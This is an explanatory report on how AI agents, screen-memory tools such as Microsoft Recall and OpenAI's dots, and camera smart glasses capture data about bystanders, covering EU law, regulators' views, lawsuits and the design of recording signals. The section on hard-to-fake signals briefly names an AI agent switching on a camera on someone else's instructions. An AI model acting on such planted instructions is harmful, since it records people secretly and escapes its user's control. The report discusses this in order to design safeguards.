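OpenAI's *Using your computer and browser* describes how ChatGPT combines these sources. On a Mac, ChatGPT needs permission to record the screen and use accessibility features before it can operate desktop apps. Users can also press two keys to attach a screenshot of the front window to a chat, along with any text the app makes available. In OpenAI's example, a user captures a thread in Slack, a workplace chat service, and asks ChatGPT what the group decided and whether a reply is needed. This is a convenient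 way to catch up, but the colleagues who wrote the thread don't learn that a copy has gone to ChatGPT.

### The people in someone else's inbox

Some people now leave much of their email to agents. In *Blame My AI Agent*, Siegler (2026) says agents control his inbox. He expects a new excuse, "I'm sorry, my AI agent didn't flag this for me," to spread.

In an invented example, a receptionist at a clinic asks an agent to answer a patient who wants to move an appointment to Thursday.

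| Step | What the agent sees | Whose data |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The inbox, with the names and first lines of 20 emails | 20 senders, including the patient |
| 2 | The patient's email, with a nurse's earlier reply below it | The patient and the nurse |
| 3 | Thursday's calendar, with eight other appointments | Eight other patients |
| 4 | The reply, as the agent writes it | The patient |

If nobody appears twice, the agent has taken in data about 29 people (20 + 1 + 8), all of them bystanders, to answer one patient. That patient gets a reply that may look as though the receptionist wrote it, and the other 28 people receive nothing.

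The receptionist would have seen much the same screens when answering by hand, but an agent may also send pictures of them to the company that runs the model, and a log may remain. *Are We There Yet?* (2026), a study of agents that operate desktop programs for blind people, notes that such logs can include screenshots, commands and a history of what the agent did. The researchers treated the logs as potentially sensitive and let only their own team see them. Some people need these agents to use a computer at all, so keeping agents away from other people's messages would limit what those people can do.

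A filter on the user's device could remove some of the data before it is sent. *MaskClaw* (2026) argues that an agent that sends raw screenshots to a remote model exposes the screen before anyone has decided what to protect. Its software decides on the device whether to allow the screenshot, mask part of it or ask the user. *CAPED* proposes showing the model only what the task requires. In a test with 28 tasks and private information planted on the screens, this greatly reduced leaks but also made the agent less useful.

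At the clinic, such a filter could show the agent which times are free on Thursday and hide the eight names. Like face blurring on camera glasses, this would protect the patients without any effort from them, but they couldn't tell whether the clinic used it. In unclear cases, the software would prompt the receptionist, not the patients.

### Microsoft Recall and Signal's response

Microsoft announced Recall for Windows on 20 May 2024. *By Default, Signal Doesn't Recall* (jlund, 2025), a post on the blog of the messaging app Signal, explains that Recall takes screenshots every few seconds and stores them in a searchable database, but doesn't act for the user. At one screenshot every five seconds, an eight-hour day would produce 5,760. They would include every chat the user had open, even messages the sender had set to disappear.

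Critics called Microsoft's Recall "creepy" and a "privacy nightmare". According to The BL:UF's *Microsoft Rebuilt Windows Recall After a Security Disaster*, the original database was unencrypted, and any app on the computer could have extracted it. Microsoft delayed the launch planned for June 2024 and made the feature opt-in. Neowin's *Windows 11 Recall will fail to capture Signal chats* reports that Microsoft also began requiring Windows Hello, which checks the user's face, fingerprint or PIN.

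Microsoft also added filters to Recall that can leave out passwords and private browsing windows, but ITdaily's *Signal Closes Windows Recall’s Eyes* notes that Recall doesn't treat messaging apps as sensitive unless the user tells it to.

Signal therefore blocked the screenshots itself in May 2025. Windows lets an app mark its window as protected, an option film services use to prevent copying. Signal now marks its window this way by default on Windows 11, so the window is blank in any screenshot. Users can turn the protection off after confirming a warning.

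| Change | For the user | For the other person in a chat |
|---|---|---|
| Recall is off until the user turns it on | Can decline it | Has no say, and doesn't learn what the user chose |
| Encryption and Windows Hello | Intruders have a harder time reading the history | Less risk of a leak, but the user can still search their messages |
| Filters for passwords and private browsing | Keeps some secrets out of the history | Almost nothing, because ordinary chats stay in |
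| Filters for apps the user selects | Can leave out a messaging app | Protected if the user thinks of it |
| Signal's block | Chats stay out by default, though some accessibility tools may not work | Protected on the user's Windows 11 computer unless the user turns the block off |

Microsoft's redesign of Recall mainly protected users from intruders and from turning it on by accident. The other person in a chat worries instead that the user will keep a searchable copy of everything they said, which encryption doesn't prevent.

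Signal's block gives the other person more protection, but only because it is on by default. The setting on Tom's computer has no effect on Ines's, and Signal's *Screen Security* says that it can't stop someone else from taking a screenshot on their own device. If Tom writes to Ines on Signal, his messages stay out of her Recall history as long as she leaves the setting on. Most people probably will, but Tom can't check whether Ines has.

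The block also has drawbacks. For example, Ines can't take an ordinary screenshot of a threatening message until she turns the block off. Signal acknowledges in its post that screen readers and magnifiers may not work properly with it, and blames Microsoft for giving app developers no finer control. jlund points out that Microsoft already excludes private browsing windows from Recall by default and argues that private messages deserve at least as much care. The comparison is fair, because private browsing mostly conceals what the user did, while a chat also contains the words of somebody who never agreed to Recall.

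Fewer than 10% of Windows 11 computers could run Recall in September 2026, according to The BL:UF. The site also reports that a researcher who broke the first version has got into the rebuilt one from an ordinary Windows login. Microsoft replied that Recall was working as designed. If so, only the user's login protects the Recall history, including any messages in it from other people.

Microsoft plans to bring Recall to more computers after making some changes, according to a German report from November, *Windows 11* (2026). It is also testing a more limited memory app. *Microsoft's Project Pantheon could be the Recall alternative Windows 11 needs* (Huculak, 2026) describes an app that saves only what the user selects and doesn't record the screen automatically. Leila still wouldn't be notified if Ines saved one of her messages, but Ines would have to select that message.

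### What OpenAI's agents show and leave out

OpenAI offers three products that observe a user's work in different ways. One is the computer-use feature in the ChatGPT app, which operates programs and websites on the user's own machine. Another is a dot, a personal assistant that keeps working between chats and has its own computer in the cloud. In *OpenAI's Dots*, Voorhees (2026) found that a new dot could at first access only that computer and asked for permission when its tasks required more.

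The third, Computer History, builds a searchable memory of what the user does on a Mac. Windows Central's *Mac users can now let ChatGPT remember their computer activity* compares it to Recall, but Computer History logs clicks, typing and switches between apps instead of capturing the screen or sound. The table draws on OpenAI's guide to computer use, Xcelcor's *ChatGPT dots can now sign in to websites for you* (2026), which summarizes OpenAI's help pages, and iGeeksBlog.

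| | Computer use | Dot | Computer History |
|---|---|---|---|
| What shows that it is active | The guide describes no separate marker | An Activity view that lists current and past tasks | An indicator in the menu bar |
| What the user can exclude | Apps and websites | Websites, and any app the user doesn't connect | Apps and websites, or everything while it is paused |
| What remains | Not covered in the guide | Memories that the user can't view or delete individually | Memory files that the user can inspect and delete |

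A person sitting next to the user might notice the pointer moving or the menu bar indicator during computer use, but would see nothing while a dot worked, because its browser runs on OpenAI's computers. Even the user has to open the Activity view to see what the dot is doing, so dots could make on-screen markers less useful for users too. Dots are also spreading quickly. OpenAI opened them to ChatGPT Plus subscribers worldwide on 2 December 2026 and turns them on by default for companies with ChatGPT Enterprise, according to its *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*.

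OpenAI has long treated passwords as a special case. According to All Global News' *OpenAI says it may store deleted Operator data*, its 2025 agent, Operator, took screenshots of its browser but stopped taking them when the user took over to type a password. Dots don't need this pause, because if the user approves a login saved in the password manager 1Password, the website receives the password but the AI model doesn't.

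These measures protect the password but not the messages in the account. After one approval, a dot stays signed in until the session expires and can read whatever the account contains. The software has an obvious cue to stop reading the screen when the user types a password, but it has no such cue when a colleague's medical news appears, unless a filter recognizes it.

OpenAI also asks for approval mainly before an agent acts. A dot should check with the user before it pays for or books something, and it hands the most sensitive actions, such as transferring money, back to the user. In OpenAI's *Workspace agents security overview*, which covers agents for companies, actions that change something need a person's approval by default. This makes sense for users, who can lose money if an agent acts wrongly. They lose nothing when it reads a colleague's message, so they have little reason to want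 a warning.

### What outlasts the screen

Deleting screenshots quickly protects users less if the software keeps notes on what they showed. Before Computer History, OpenAI tested a feature called Chronicle that did capture the screen. OpenAI's *Chronicle* states that the software deleted screenshots older than six hours while it was running. Before deleting them, it sent some to OpenAI's servers, which turned them into written memories that stayed on the user's computer as unencrypted text. If Leila had mentioned an illness in a chat, the screenshot of her message would soon have been deleted, but a note about her illness might have remained.

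An agent with a connected account may not need to read the screen. According to OpenAI's help pages, quoted in Digital Applied (2026), ChatGPT may make an indexed copy of a connected Gmail account and keep it in sync. The copy could then include an email from Leila that Ines hasn't opened yet.

OpenAI says it doesn't train its general models on data taken directly from connected Google apps. But OpenAI's *Google App for ChatGPT Data Controls FAQ* lists exceptions, including data that appears in ChatGPT's response. If Ines asks for a summary of Leila's email, the response will contain some of what Leila wrote, so it seems to fall under that exception. Ines can turn off training in her settings, but Leila can't change that setting for her.

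OpenAI's documentation for Chronicle told users not to record communications with others without their consent. For Computer History, OpenAI advises users to turn the feature off during conversations unless they have "prior express consent", according to IT Brief New Zealand. Users must also agree during set-up to pause it on audio and video calls. A reviewer at MacStories welcomed the reminder but doubted that many people would comply, even though pausing takes one click.

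The advice is practical for calls, which have a beginning and an end, but much less so for written messages, which arrive all day. Ines can't ask Leila for consent before a message pops up, because she doesn't know when Leila will write. She could exclude her messaging apps from Computer History, and a maker that gives this advice could exclude them by default. Users would lose some of the context they want, but they could add an app after asking the people they talk to there.

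### Whether users know what agents see

Zhang and colleagues interviewed 15 people in China, 14 of them men, who used agents such as OpenAI's Operator, Anthropic's Claude Computer Use and AutoGLM. Many had no clear idea of what the agents collected or who received it. One admitted not having read the privacy policies. All 15 had a university degree, and they used agents mostly for work such as programming, data reports and market research, so a more typical group of users might well know less.

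Some of the participants' guesses have turned out to be more accurate than the researchers expected. A few believed that agents could collect company files stored on their laptops, which the paper treats as a mistake. By late 2026, however, ChatGPT's desktop app could work with files on the user's computer when a task needed them. Others suspected, without evidence, that agents sent their data to cloud servers or used it for training. Both are true of some products with some settings, but most users won't check which apply each time a product changes.

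The researchers then built an add-on that shows users what an agent is about to read. It highlights private information on a web page and hides the less sensitive items from the agent by default. For highly sensitive items, it stops the agent until the user allows or refuses access. Fourteen people compared it with two other versions, one that gave no notice and one that gave notice but no control. They felt their privacy was at less risk with the add-on and didn't find it more tiring to use.

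In a separate technical test, however, the add-on detected private information with an average accuracy of 75.4%, although it reached 100% for addresses and health information. A user who relied on the highlights could easily assume that everything else on the page was harmless, and so feel safer than they were.

The study was about users, so it can't show what senders know. Senders probably know less than users, since they have no settings to check and may not know that the recipient has an agent.

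### Agents that say what they are

A sender could learn that an agent is involved if the agent's reply is labelled. In *AI Gone Rogue*, Saeed (2026) describes an odd message from a colleague that the colleague's AI agent had written. Saeed then told his own agent to state in every message to colleagues that it was automated, and to add a moving picture of HAL, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. He notes that an agent can fail to follow such an instruction. A mail or chat service that added the label itself would be more reliable.

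Some agents already introduce themselves to strangers. In *When the Senders Are Machines*, Kgomo describes a September 2026 email from "Christopher", which said it was an AI agent and offered advice on a publishing tool. Kgomo still couldn't tell whether a person had used software to get in touch or the software had made contact on its own, or who would be responsible for the exchange. A more useful introduction would name the person or company responsible.

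Labels on replies are useful, but they reach few of the people whose data an agent reads. At the clinic, only one of the 29 people would see a label, and only after the agent had read that person's email. Someone who wanted to keep a message away from agents would need to know before sending it that an agent might read it, for instance from a note in the recipient's email address or profile.

Some agents in the cloud now also identify themselves to websites by signing their traffic, so that a website can check who runs them (Loosemore, 2026, *Know Your Agent*). Others work through the user's own browser and may look like an ordinary customer who has logged in. Loosemore proposes that organizations check an agent's signature and what its user has allowed it to do, and that they limit important actions, such as with a spending cap, in case an agent doesn't declare itself.

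That proposal deals mainly with what agents do, such as buying or booking. A website could also use the signature to protect its other members, perhaps by hiding their posts from agents or telling members when an agent has read a conversation. But these restrictions would apply only to agents that declare themselves. If the restrictions were a nuisance, makers would have a reason to run their agents in the user's browser instead, and members would be worse off than before because nobody could tell which readers were agents.

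### Messages marked as not for capture

Senders might prefer to mark a message so that software can't copy it. Signal's block is the nearest existing example, but it covers the whole app and the recipient controls it. It also works only on Windows, so it doesn't stop Computer History on a Mac. In its post, Signal asks operating system makers to let apps deny access to any AI built into the system. This would help with AI that reads other apps' contents without taking screenshots.

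Even with such a tool, the app's developer would make the decision. Letting each sender set a mark would need more cooperation, because the messaging app would have to pass the mark on and the recipient's operating system and agent would have to obey it. The mark couldn't stop a recipient from photographing the screen with a phone, but most copying by agents isn't deliberate. Ines had no use for Leila's message, and her agent took its screenshot only to fill in a purchase form, so even a mark that was easy to get round would have kept the message out.

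A blind recipient may need software to read a message aloud, and a recipient facing harassment may need to keep a copy. A "do not read" mark would prevent both. A "do not store this or train on it" mark would let the screen reader work and still keep Leila's message out of the agent's logs. The recipient facing harassment would need a way to override that mark, and Leila would then have to trust Ines not to use it on her message.

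## Notice and consent for people who are recorded: the law

In the European Union, the law gives Leila some protection that doesn't depend on Ines's goodwill. Under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, anyone who processes personal data needs a legal basis and normally has to inform the people concerned. The law covers robots, meeting assistants and computer-use agents as well as cameras, but regulators have worked out what it means for bystanders mostly by examining smart glasses.

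Their main joint document is a statement adopted on 13 October 2026 by the EDPB, which brings together the EU's national data protection authorities. It is not binding. Rijo (2026), in *EDPB says smart glasses makers can't rely on wearers*, notes that its 36 paragraphs name no manufacturer and oblige no particular company to do anything. The EDPB calls them "preliminary reflections". To penalize a company, a regulator would have to open a case and apply the GDPR to its product. But the regulators that would bring such cases adopted the statement, so it is a good guide to how they would argue.

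### Who is responsible for a recording

According to the EDPB, up to three parties may be controllers, separately or jointly, when somebody uses smart glasses, depending on who decides why and how to process the data.

| Party | When it is a controller |
|---|---|
| Wearer | When posting footage on a public account, or using the glasses for work, politics or another non-personal purpose |
| Manufacturer | When it decides, alone or with others, why and how to process the data |
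| AI provider | In the same circumstances, notably when it analyses a picture with other people in it to answer the wearer's question |

Under the household exemption, the GDPR does not apply to smart-glasses wearers when their activity is purely personal. The EDPB's examples are sending a photo only to a relative or friend, and using the glasses for translation in a private setting. Other laws still apply, including criminal law.

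The EDPB wants regulators to read this exemption narrowly. It cites three judgments in which the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) refused the exemption to people who were not running a business. In *Ryneš* (2014), a man's home security camera also filmed the public footpath. In *Lindqvist* (2003), a church volunteer wrote about colleagues on a web page. In *Buivids* (2019), a man posted a video of police officers on YouTube.

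The law firm Noerr argues in *Private video recordings made using wearables in public spaces* that this reading no longer fits cameras that people carry around. The exemption's wording concerns the purpose of the activity, not the place, and someone who films a holiday memory with glasses has the same purpose as someone who films it with a phone. This is a fair argument against treating every tourist like the owner of a security camera, which films the same spot all day. But Noerr also accepts that the limits should depend on how much the recording interferes with other people's rights. Glasses may well interfere more than a phone, because people nearby are less likely to realize they are being filmed.

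If Ines wore camera glasses during the call with the supplier, she or her employer would have to inform Tom, even under Noerr's reading, because she would be using them for work.

The exemption doesn't cover the companies behind the glasses. Suppose Ines asks her glasses to translate a label at a family party, and a cousin is standing in the background. Ines is exempt, but the company that analyses the picture can be a controller for the cousin's data. The EDPB says such companies "should not rely on the users' actions" to meet their own duties, including the duty to inform others. If they could, nobody might have to tell the cousin anything, since the GDPR doesn't require Ines to. She also may not know what the company does with the picture. By the same reasoning, the disclaimers in video doorbell policies don't relieve the makers of their own duties.

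A company cannot easily inform strangers it has no way to contact. SmarterArticles' *Smart Glasses Film Strangers* (2026) quotes the EDPB's view that privacy notices "do not seem sufficient or appropriate" for informing them. Most of the warning therefore has to come from the glasses.

### The signals regulators want

The EDPB recommends several signals, which SmarterArticles lists from the later part of the statement:

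- indicator lights that people can see in many lighting conditions
- sounds, such as a shutter click
- voice activation, so that people nearby hear the command
- smartphone alerts for people who opt in
- frames that look different from ordinary glasses.

The EDPB says in the statement that these signals should be impossible or difficult for wearers to disable, and that the glasses should not record while something covers the indicator. It adds in footnotes that people with visual impairments may not see a light, and that others could mistake a white one for a reflection or sun glare. The EDPB also encourages industry standards and campaigns to teach people how to recognize the glasses, and says wearers should explicitly tell others that they are using them.

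Consent has to come before the recording, so it matters when each signal reaches people. A light or a shutter click comes when the camera is already working. A distinctive frame can warn people earlier, and so can a spoken command, if only by a second. But distinctive frames have a drawback for wearers, many of whom chose the glasses because they look ordinary.

The EDPB counts analysing a camera image for an AI answer as processing, as it does taking photos and videos, and expects companies to be open about it. Makers could miss this if they take EDPB chair Anu Talus's request for glasses that make "their recording obvious" to cover only photos and videos. The second-generation Ray-Ban Meta glasses do not appear to meet the EDPB's expectation, since their light stays off during AI questions.

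### Ticket inspectors with body cameras

In a case about body cameras on Stockholm's public transport, the CJEU settled when people who are recorded must receive notice. The city's public transport company, Storstockholms Lokaltrafik, had given the cameras to its ticket inspectors. Pingen (2026), in *ECJ Clarifies GDPR Information Duties for Body Cameras in Public Transport*, explains that the cameras recorded images and sound throughout each shift. They overwrote the footage after a short time unless someone chose to keep it. In June 2021 the Swedish data protection authority fined the company 16 million kronor for several breaches of the GDPR, according to PPC Land's *Body cameras require immediate disclosure under GDPR, EU court rules*.

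The CJEU had to decide whether Article 13 or Article 14 of the GDPR applied. Under Article 13, a controller that collects data from a person must inform that person at the time. Under Article 14, a controller that gets the data from somewhere else may have up to a month to inform people, and doesn't have to inform them at all if doing so would take disproportionate effort. There was an argument for applying Article 14, because a passenger who is being filmed doesn't hand over any data.

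Advocate General Medina, who advised the court, rejected that argument. In Medina's view, observing people collects data directly from them, even if they do nothing and don't know about it. On 18 December 2025 the court agreed that Article 13 applied. The law firm Lewis Silkin explains in *A CJEU holiday gift* (2025) that the company must say who is processing the data, why and how when it collects the data. Under the other rule, it could have filmed passengers first and explained later, and many of them would never have found out.

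In its press release, *GDPR* (2025), the CJEU says that inspectors can give the most important privacy information on a warning sign and the rest in a place that is easy to reach, without reciting it all.

The Stockholm cameras overwrote most of their footage without anyone watching it, but the duty to inform arises when a camera collects the data, even if no one saves it. A maker of always-on glasses would therefore have trouble arguing that bystanders need no notice because the glasses soon discard the pictures.

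The ruling probably also covers delivery robots that film identifiable people. They collect data by observation, and the household exemption doesn't apply because a company runs them. A sign on the robot with a link to a fuller notice might be enough. Leila's position is weaker because the vendor of Ines's agent gets her message from Ines's screen, not by observing her. If the vendor is a controller, the slower rule would probably apply. The vendor might then argue that contacting everyone whose message appears on a customer's screen would take too much effort.

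### How Hamburg tests consent and legitimate interest

A controller must also have a legal basis for using the data. The two most plausible for smart glasses are consent and legitimate interest. Legitimate interest doesn't require anyone's consent, but the controller must have a genuine interest, the processing must be necessary for it, and the rights and reasonable expectations of the people affected must not outweigh it.

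Hamburg's data protection commissioner applied both in the September report on the Ray-Ban Meta glasses. The table condenses the account by PPC Land.

| Use | Consent from strangers | Legitimate interest |
|---|---|---|
| Photo or video | Possible only if the wearer actively informs them first | Usually fails unless the wearer makes them aware |
| AI question about the scene | They must also know that their data may go to Meta AI | Usually fails, with a possible exception for visually impaired wearers |
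| AI training | Fails, because they don't know about it | Fails |

The commissioner accepts that a grandparent filming a birthday party is exempt, but a commuter who can have an AI assistant analyse strangers on a train is more like someone operating a body camera. According to MLex's *Meta AI Glasses use will usually breach EU privacy rules* (2026), the commissioner concludes overall that wearers generally may not record people beyond their close family and friends.

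In Hamburg's view, the recording light doesn't produce valid consent, because people overlook it too easily. Wearers would have to announce the recording aloud, wear a visible sign or otherwise make sure people understand that they are being recorded. The same steps would help a wearer who relies on legitimate interest instead of consent. The balance of interests usually favours the bystander because the glasses can record covertly, so a wearer who openly tells people about the recording has a better case, even if nobody has agreed to it.

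Asking an AI about people requires more explanation to them than taking their photo. A person might be happy to appear in the background of a holiday picture but object to a company's software analysing their clothes or conversation. The commissioner also counts mentioning someone by name to the assistant as processing their data, so Ines could become responsible for Tom's data without pointing the camera at him.

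The exception for visually impaired wearers is narrow, and each case needs its own assessment. These wearers may need the glasses to find their way, identify objects and take part in social life, and this interest can outweigh a bystander's. The commissioner adds that people can often recognize such wearers by a cane, a guide dog or an armband. This argument is weaker than the one about need, because a cane shows that someone may be blind but not that their glasses contain a camera. Many people with low vision also don't carry a cane.

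The Hamburg commissioner is strictest about the use of data for training. If the wearer has not opted out, the commissioner considers the household exemption unavailable, because the data leave the wearer's private life and serve a company's own purpose. The wearer and Meta then become joint controllers, and each needs a legal basis. One precedent is *Fashion ID* (2019), in which the CJEU held an online shop partly responsible for data that Facebook's "Like" button collected from the shop's visitors.

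Hamburg's reasoning seems to go further than the EDPB's statement. Under the EDPB's statement, someone who uses the glasses for private translation is exempt, and the AI provider is responsible for its own processing. Under Hamburg's reasoning, the same wearer could be responsible for strangers' data because of a default setting. That is hard on people who have never opened the privacy menu. It may also be less effective, since regulators can't pursue every wearer, but Meta could exclude bystanders from its training data for all wearers at once.

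The commissioner's case against the training itself is stronger. Personal data can become embedded in a model, and someone may later be able to extract it. Bystanders can object only through a process that is more cumbersome than the wearer's and doesn't undo past use. The EDPB reached a similar view a month later. It considers legitimate interest "particularly difficult to demonstrate" for AI training that bystanders wouldn't expect, though it doesn't rule it out.

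Hamburg's exception for visually impaired wearers covers using the glasses, and the argument for it doesn't depend on Meta training on the pictures. A blind wearer's legal position would be much safer with training turned off. It would be better still if Meta turned it off for them, because the settings can be hard to find.

### The case for existing safeguards and looser rules

Meta has responded to worries about secret recording mainly with technical measures. Its glasses have a light and are meant to stop recording if the light is covered or damaged, and the assistant blurs faces. In September 2026, Paris prosecutors announced several investigations into the filming of women on the street without their consent. Meta responded that it had taken multiple steps to prevent tampering with the light, according to an Agence France-Presse report cited by SmarterArticles. The test that TechRadar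 reported on supports Meta's claim that the glasses stop recording when the light is covered.

But better tamper detection doesn't answer Hamburg's objection that people overlook the light even when it is on. Blurring could help Meta more. If the glasses removed everything that identified a bystander before sending the picture anywhere, much of the argument about training would no longer apply, though blurring faces alone leaves other identifying details in the picture.

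Meta can also point to a May 2025 ruling by the Cologne Higher Regional Court, which found that the company could rely on legitimate interest to train AI on adult users' public Facebook and Instagram posts. PPC Land reports that Hamburg's commissioner distinguishes that case from smart glasses because those users had accounts, had chosen to publish the posts and could opt out after an information campaign. A stranger in front of a pair of glasses has done none of this and usually has no chance to object in time. The distinction is convincing, but a court could still disagree with the regulator.

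Soares reports that European Commission executive vice-president Henna Virkkunen expressed confidence in the current rules but saw a need for safeguards. Around the start of December, she told ministers that the glasses' benefits for medicine and disabled people don't exempt them from EU law. Belgium, France, Germany, the Netherlands and Spain have asked for a coordinated EU position.

The Commission's confidence in the content of the law is reasonable, since on Hamburg's reading the GDPR already forbids much of what worries people. Enforcement is the weak point. The glasses have been on sale for years, the EDPB's statement doesn't bind anyone, and a breach is hard to pursue if the person affected never learns of it. Theresia Crone, an activist and law student, told Soares that it is very difficult to prove that a company has used someone's data to train AI.

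Meanwhile, the EU may loosen the rules on training. A package of amendments known as the data omnibus would explicitly recognize legitimate interest as a legal basis for it. The versions differ on what people could do about it:

| Text | Right to object to AI training |
|---|---|
| Commission's proposal | Unconditional |
| Council's position of October 2026 | The ordinary right in Article 21 of the GDPR, under which a company can sometimes continue despite the objection |

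The Council represents the member states, and its text is not yet law. Kleanthi Sardeli of noyb, a privacy group, says it would allow companies "to continue training without obstacles". That may be too strong, because Article 21 requires a company to show compelling grounds for continuing. But people would have to give reasons for objecting, and companies would start from a stronger legal position.

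Bystanders would lose less than Meta's users from this change, because even an unconditional right to object is of little use to people who don't know anyone filmed them. The recognition of legitimate interest could affect bystanders more. Whether Hamburg's conclusion still held would depend on how much weight the final text gave to the expectations of people who never dealt with the company.

### Bans, lawsuits and a veto

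The German law against everyday-looking devices intended for secret recording covers their sale, so authorities can act before anyone uses them. On 12 August 2026 HateAid, a German organization that supports victims of digital violence, filed a criminal complaint under this law. The complaint is against the managements of Meta's Irish subsidiary, Ray-Ban, Oakley and four retail chains, according to HateAid's *Big Brother auf der Nase* (2026). A conviction could bring a fine or up to two years in prison, and the authorities could confiscate the profits.

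HateAid concentrates on the second-generation Wayfarer, which people can hardly tell from the popular sunglasses of the same name. This supports the claim that the glasses look like an everyday object. It is harder to show that they are intended for secret filming, because Meta advertises them for other purposes and fits them with a light. Because of that light, Germany's Federal Network Agency saw no grounds for a ban. Hamburg's commissioner, Thomas Fuchs, disagrees and has called the glasses "disguised cameras" that may fall under this law, according to Next Reality's *Meta smart glasses privacy concerns in Europe*. Carey (2026), in *Meta Glasses Face Growing Privacy Scrutiny Across Europe*, reports that Fuchs considers an outright ban possible.

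If the glasses are legal because of the light, Hamburg's findings on its visibility weaken the agency's position. HateAid stresses that the companies are innocent until proven guilty. Its complaint asks prosecutors to investigate and is not a charge.

A ban would protect people who never notice the glasses, but it would also deprive blind wearers of them. HateAid's other demands could allow a compromise in which makers may sell the glasses only if people can recognize them, for instance by a colour marking around the camera, and if the safeguards resist tampering.

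On 24 November the Federation of German Consumer Organizations sued Ray-Ban, arguing that buyers didn't learn that using the glasses in public can breach privacy law. It has also started proceedings against Meta over its advertising. If, as Hamburg says, wearers may become controllers, buyers have good reason to want to know that before they pay.

In the Netherlands, groups including the consumer organization Consumentenbond asked an Amsterdam court on 26 November to halt sales of Meta's AI glasses. They also want changes to the glasses already in use and a ban on training AI with recordings of people in the country. Soares reports that a ruling should come by 24 December. A week before the groups went to court, the Dutch data protection authority had examined six models and advised consumers not to buy AI camera glasses for general use for now.

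Norway has proposed temporary restrictions. It isn't an EU member, but the GDPR applies there through the European Economic Area. These restrictions could make sense while companies are still changing the glasses every few months, because a permanent rule about a particular light might soon be out of date. California's governor vetoed new legislation in September 2026. The state still requires all-party consent for recording confidential conversations, but that doesn't protect people who are filmed without sound in the street.

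| Route | Stage reached |
|---|---|
| HateAid's criminal complaint in Germany | Filed in August 2026 |
| German consumer federation's suit against Ray-Ban | Filed in November 2026 |
| Dutch request to halt sales | Ruling due by 24 December 2026 |
| Norway's temporary restrictions | Proposed |
| California's bill | Vetoed in September 2026 |

Restrictions in particular places may arrive sooner than any of these. Hamburg's state parliament called in September for a ban on smart glasses in the city's swimming pools and on its public transport, and the Dutch authority urges venue owners to ban them through house rules. A pool owner doesn't have to prove what Meta intended or work out who the controller is. Staff would still have to recognize the glasses, which is difficult if they look like ordinary glasses.

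### A few seconds to react

Under the GDPR, consent has to be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous, and a company or wearer has to obtain it before recording. Consent obtained afterwards "would not be valid", according to the EDPB. A light that comes on when the camera starts therefore can't secure consent. At best, it gives the notice that is due at that moment.

Take an invented example in which Tom is walking towards a stranger who is filming with smart glasses. He can make out the light from five metres away, and each of them walks at 1.4 metres a second. They meet after

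5 ÷ (1.4 + 1.4) ≈ 1.8 seconds.

In that time Tom would have to notice the light, know what it means, work out who is filming and why, and decide whether he minds. The camera may have had him in view from much further away. He may not know what the light means, because in a HateAid survey cited by Soares, 61% of adults didn't recognize it as a recording signal. HateAid campaigns against the glasses, but the result is consistent with regulators' warnings.

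If Tom walks on, he hasn't consented, because the GDPR requires a clear affirmative act and silence isn't one. Sardeli points out that if he objects, he has to approach the wearer and ask for the footage to be deleted. He might not want to approach a stranger, particularly late at night. Even if the wearer deletes the clip, they might not be able to retrieve what has already gone to an AI provider.

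Earlier notice would give people more time to decide. A passenger who reads on a sign at the station that inspectors wear cameras can think about it before meeting one, and a swimmer can ask at the entrance whether the pool allows smart glasses. The passenger still needs to get to work, so the extra time doesn't give them a free choice. A street has no entrance where anyone could put up a sign.

Consent makes most sense for people the wearer is already dealing with, such as a friend across the table or a colleague in a meeting. The wearer can ask them and put the glasses away if the answer is no. The law protects strangers in the background more when it limits what wearers and companies may do without their consent, for example by banning cameras in changing rooms and the use of strangers' faces in training data. Strangers would still benefit from a signal they can see, since they might cross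 the road or complain to a regulator, but companies shouldn't treat their failure to do either as permission.

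## Signals designed to be hard to fake

The EDPB wants recording signals that wearers can't easily disable. But others might also cause a camera to run without a signal: an intruder who has broken into the device, its maker, who may profit from the data, or an AI agent running on it, which may switch on the camera by mistake or on someone else's instructions. A design that stops one of these four often does little about the others.

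### Why some signals are believable

Economists and biologists have long studied what makes a signal reliable when the sender has a reason to lie. Michael Spence's "Job Market Signaling" (1973) gives the classic account. In its example, some workers are worth 2 to an employer and others only 1, but employers can't tell them apart. A unit of education costs the better workers 0.5 and the others 1. Suppose employers pay 2 to anyone with 1.5 units of education and 1 to everyone else. The better workers get the education because it costs them 0.75 and raises their pay by 1. The others don't, because it would cost them 1.5. Employers can then identify the better workers by their education, even if it taught them nothing useful.

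In 1975 the biologist Amotz Zahavi made a similar argument about animals. On this view, a peacock's tail is good evidence of health because a weak bird couldn't carry one and survive. Other signals are reliable simply because they are impossible to fake. The biologists John Maynard Smith and David Harper give the example of a tiger scratching a tree trunk as high as it can, which shows its size because a small tiger can't reach as high as a big one.

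A maker can easily keep an ordinary recording light dark while the device records, and an owner can cover it with tape, so designers have to add something that makes cheating harder. Wired camera lights and Apple's isolated on-screen dot make it harder mainly for intruders, and tamper detection on camera glasses makes it harder for owners. A closed lens cover, or the retracted lens of the bedside robot Nuni, is harder to fake because it blocks the view whatever the software does.

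The table shows how far each design prevents or exposes secret recording by each of the four.

| Design | Outside intruder | Owner | Maker | Agent's own software |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cover over a webcam | Stops pictures, not sound | No | Stops pictures if another company made the cover | Stops pictures, not sound |
| Microphone that has power only when open | Stops sound while closed | No | Partly, because people can see the break in the power supply | Stops sound while closed |
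| Enforced recording light | Yes, unless the intruder gets below the operating system | No | No | Yes |
| Sealed log of sensor use | Exposes it later | Exposes it later, but only on the device with the log | No | Exposes it later |
| App that detects camera glasses | Shows that glasses are near, not that they are recording | Same | Same, as long as the glasses broadcast the maker's number | Same |
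| Signed statement from the device | Yes, if the chip that signs it is secure | Partly | No | Yes, if the chip is secure |
| Independent test | Can find weaknesses before an intruder uses them | No, if the owner alters the device later | Partly | Partly |

### Covers that close by themselves

Many laptop owners already cover their webcams. *Users Protect Their Privacy If They Can* (Machuletz, Sendt and colleagues) reports an October 2015 survey of 113 people using laptops in libraries, cafés, canteens and trains around Münster, a German university town. While each person filled in the questionnaire, the interviewer quietly noted whether the webcam had a cover, and 32% did. Only three people said they had covered their phone's front camera. Most participants were under 30, so the figure may not hold for older people.

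A webcam cover protects only people who remember to close it. In *Smart Webcam Cover*, Do, Park and colleagues (2021) surveyed 200 Americans who used one, and 61.5% could recall a recent time when they had left it open but would have wanted it closed. The researchers didn't ask how often this happened, so covers may still be closed most of the time. In interviews, some people said such a lapse had frightened or embarrassed them, while others weren't bothered. One person noticed the open cover from across the room after a shower and found it easier to dress in the bedroom than to walk over and close it.

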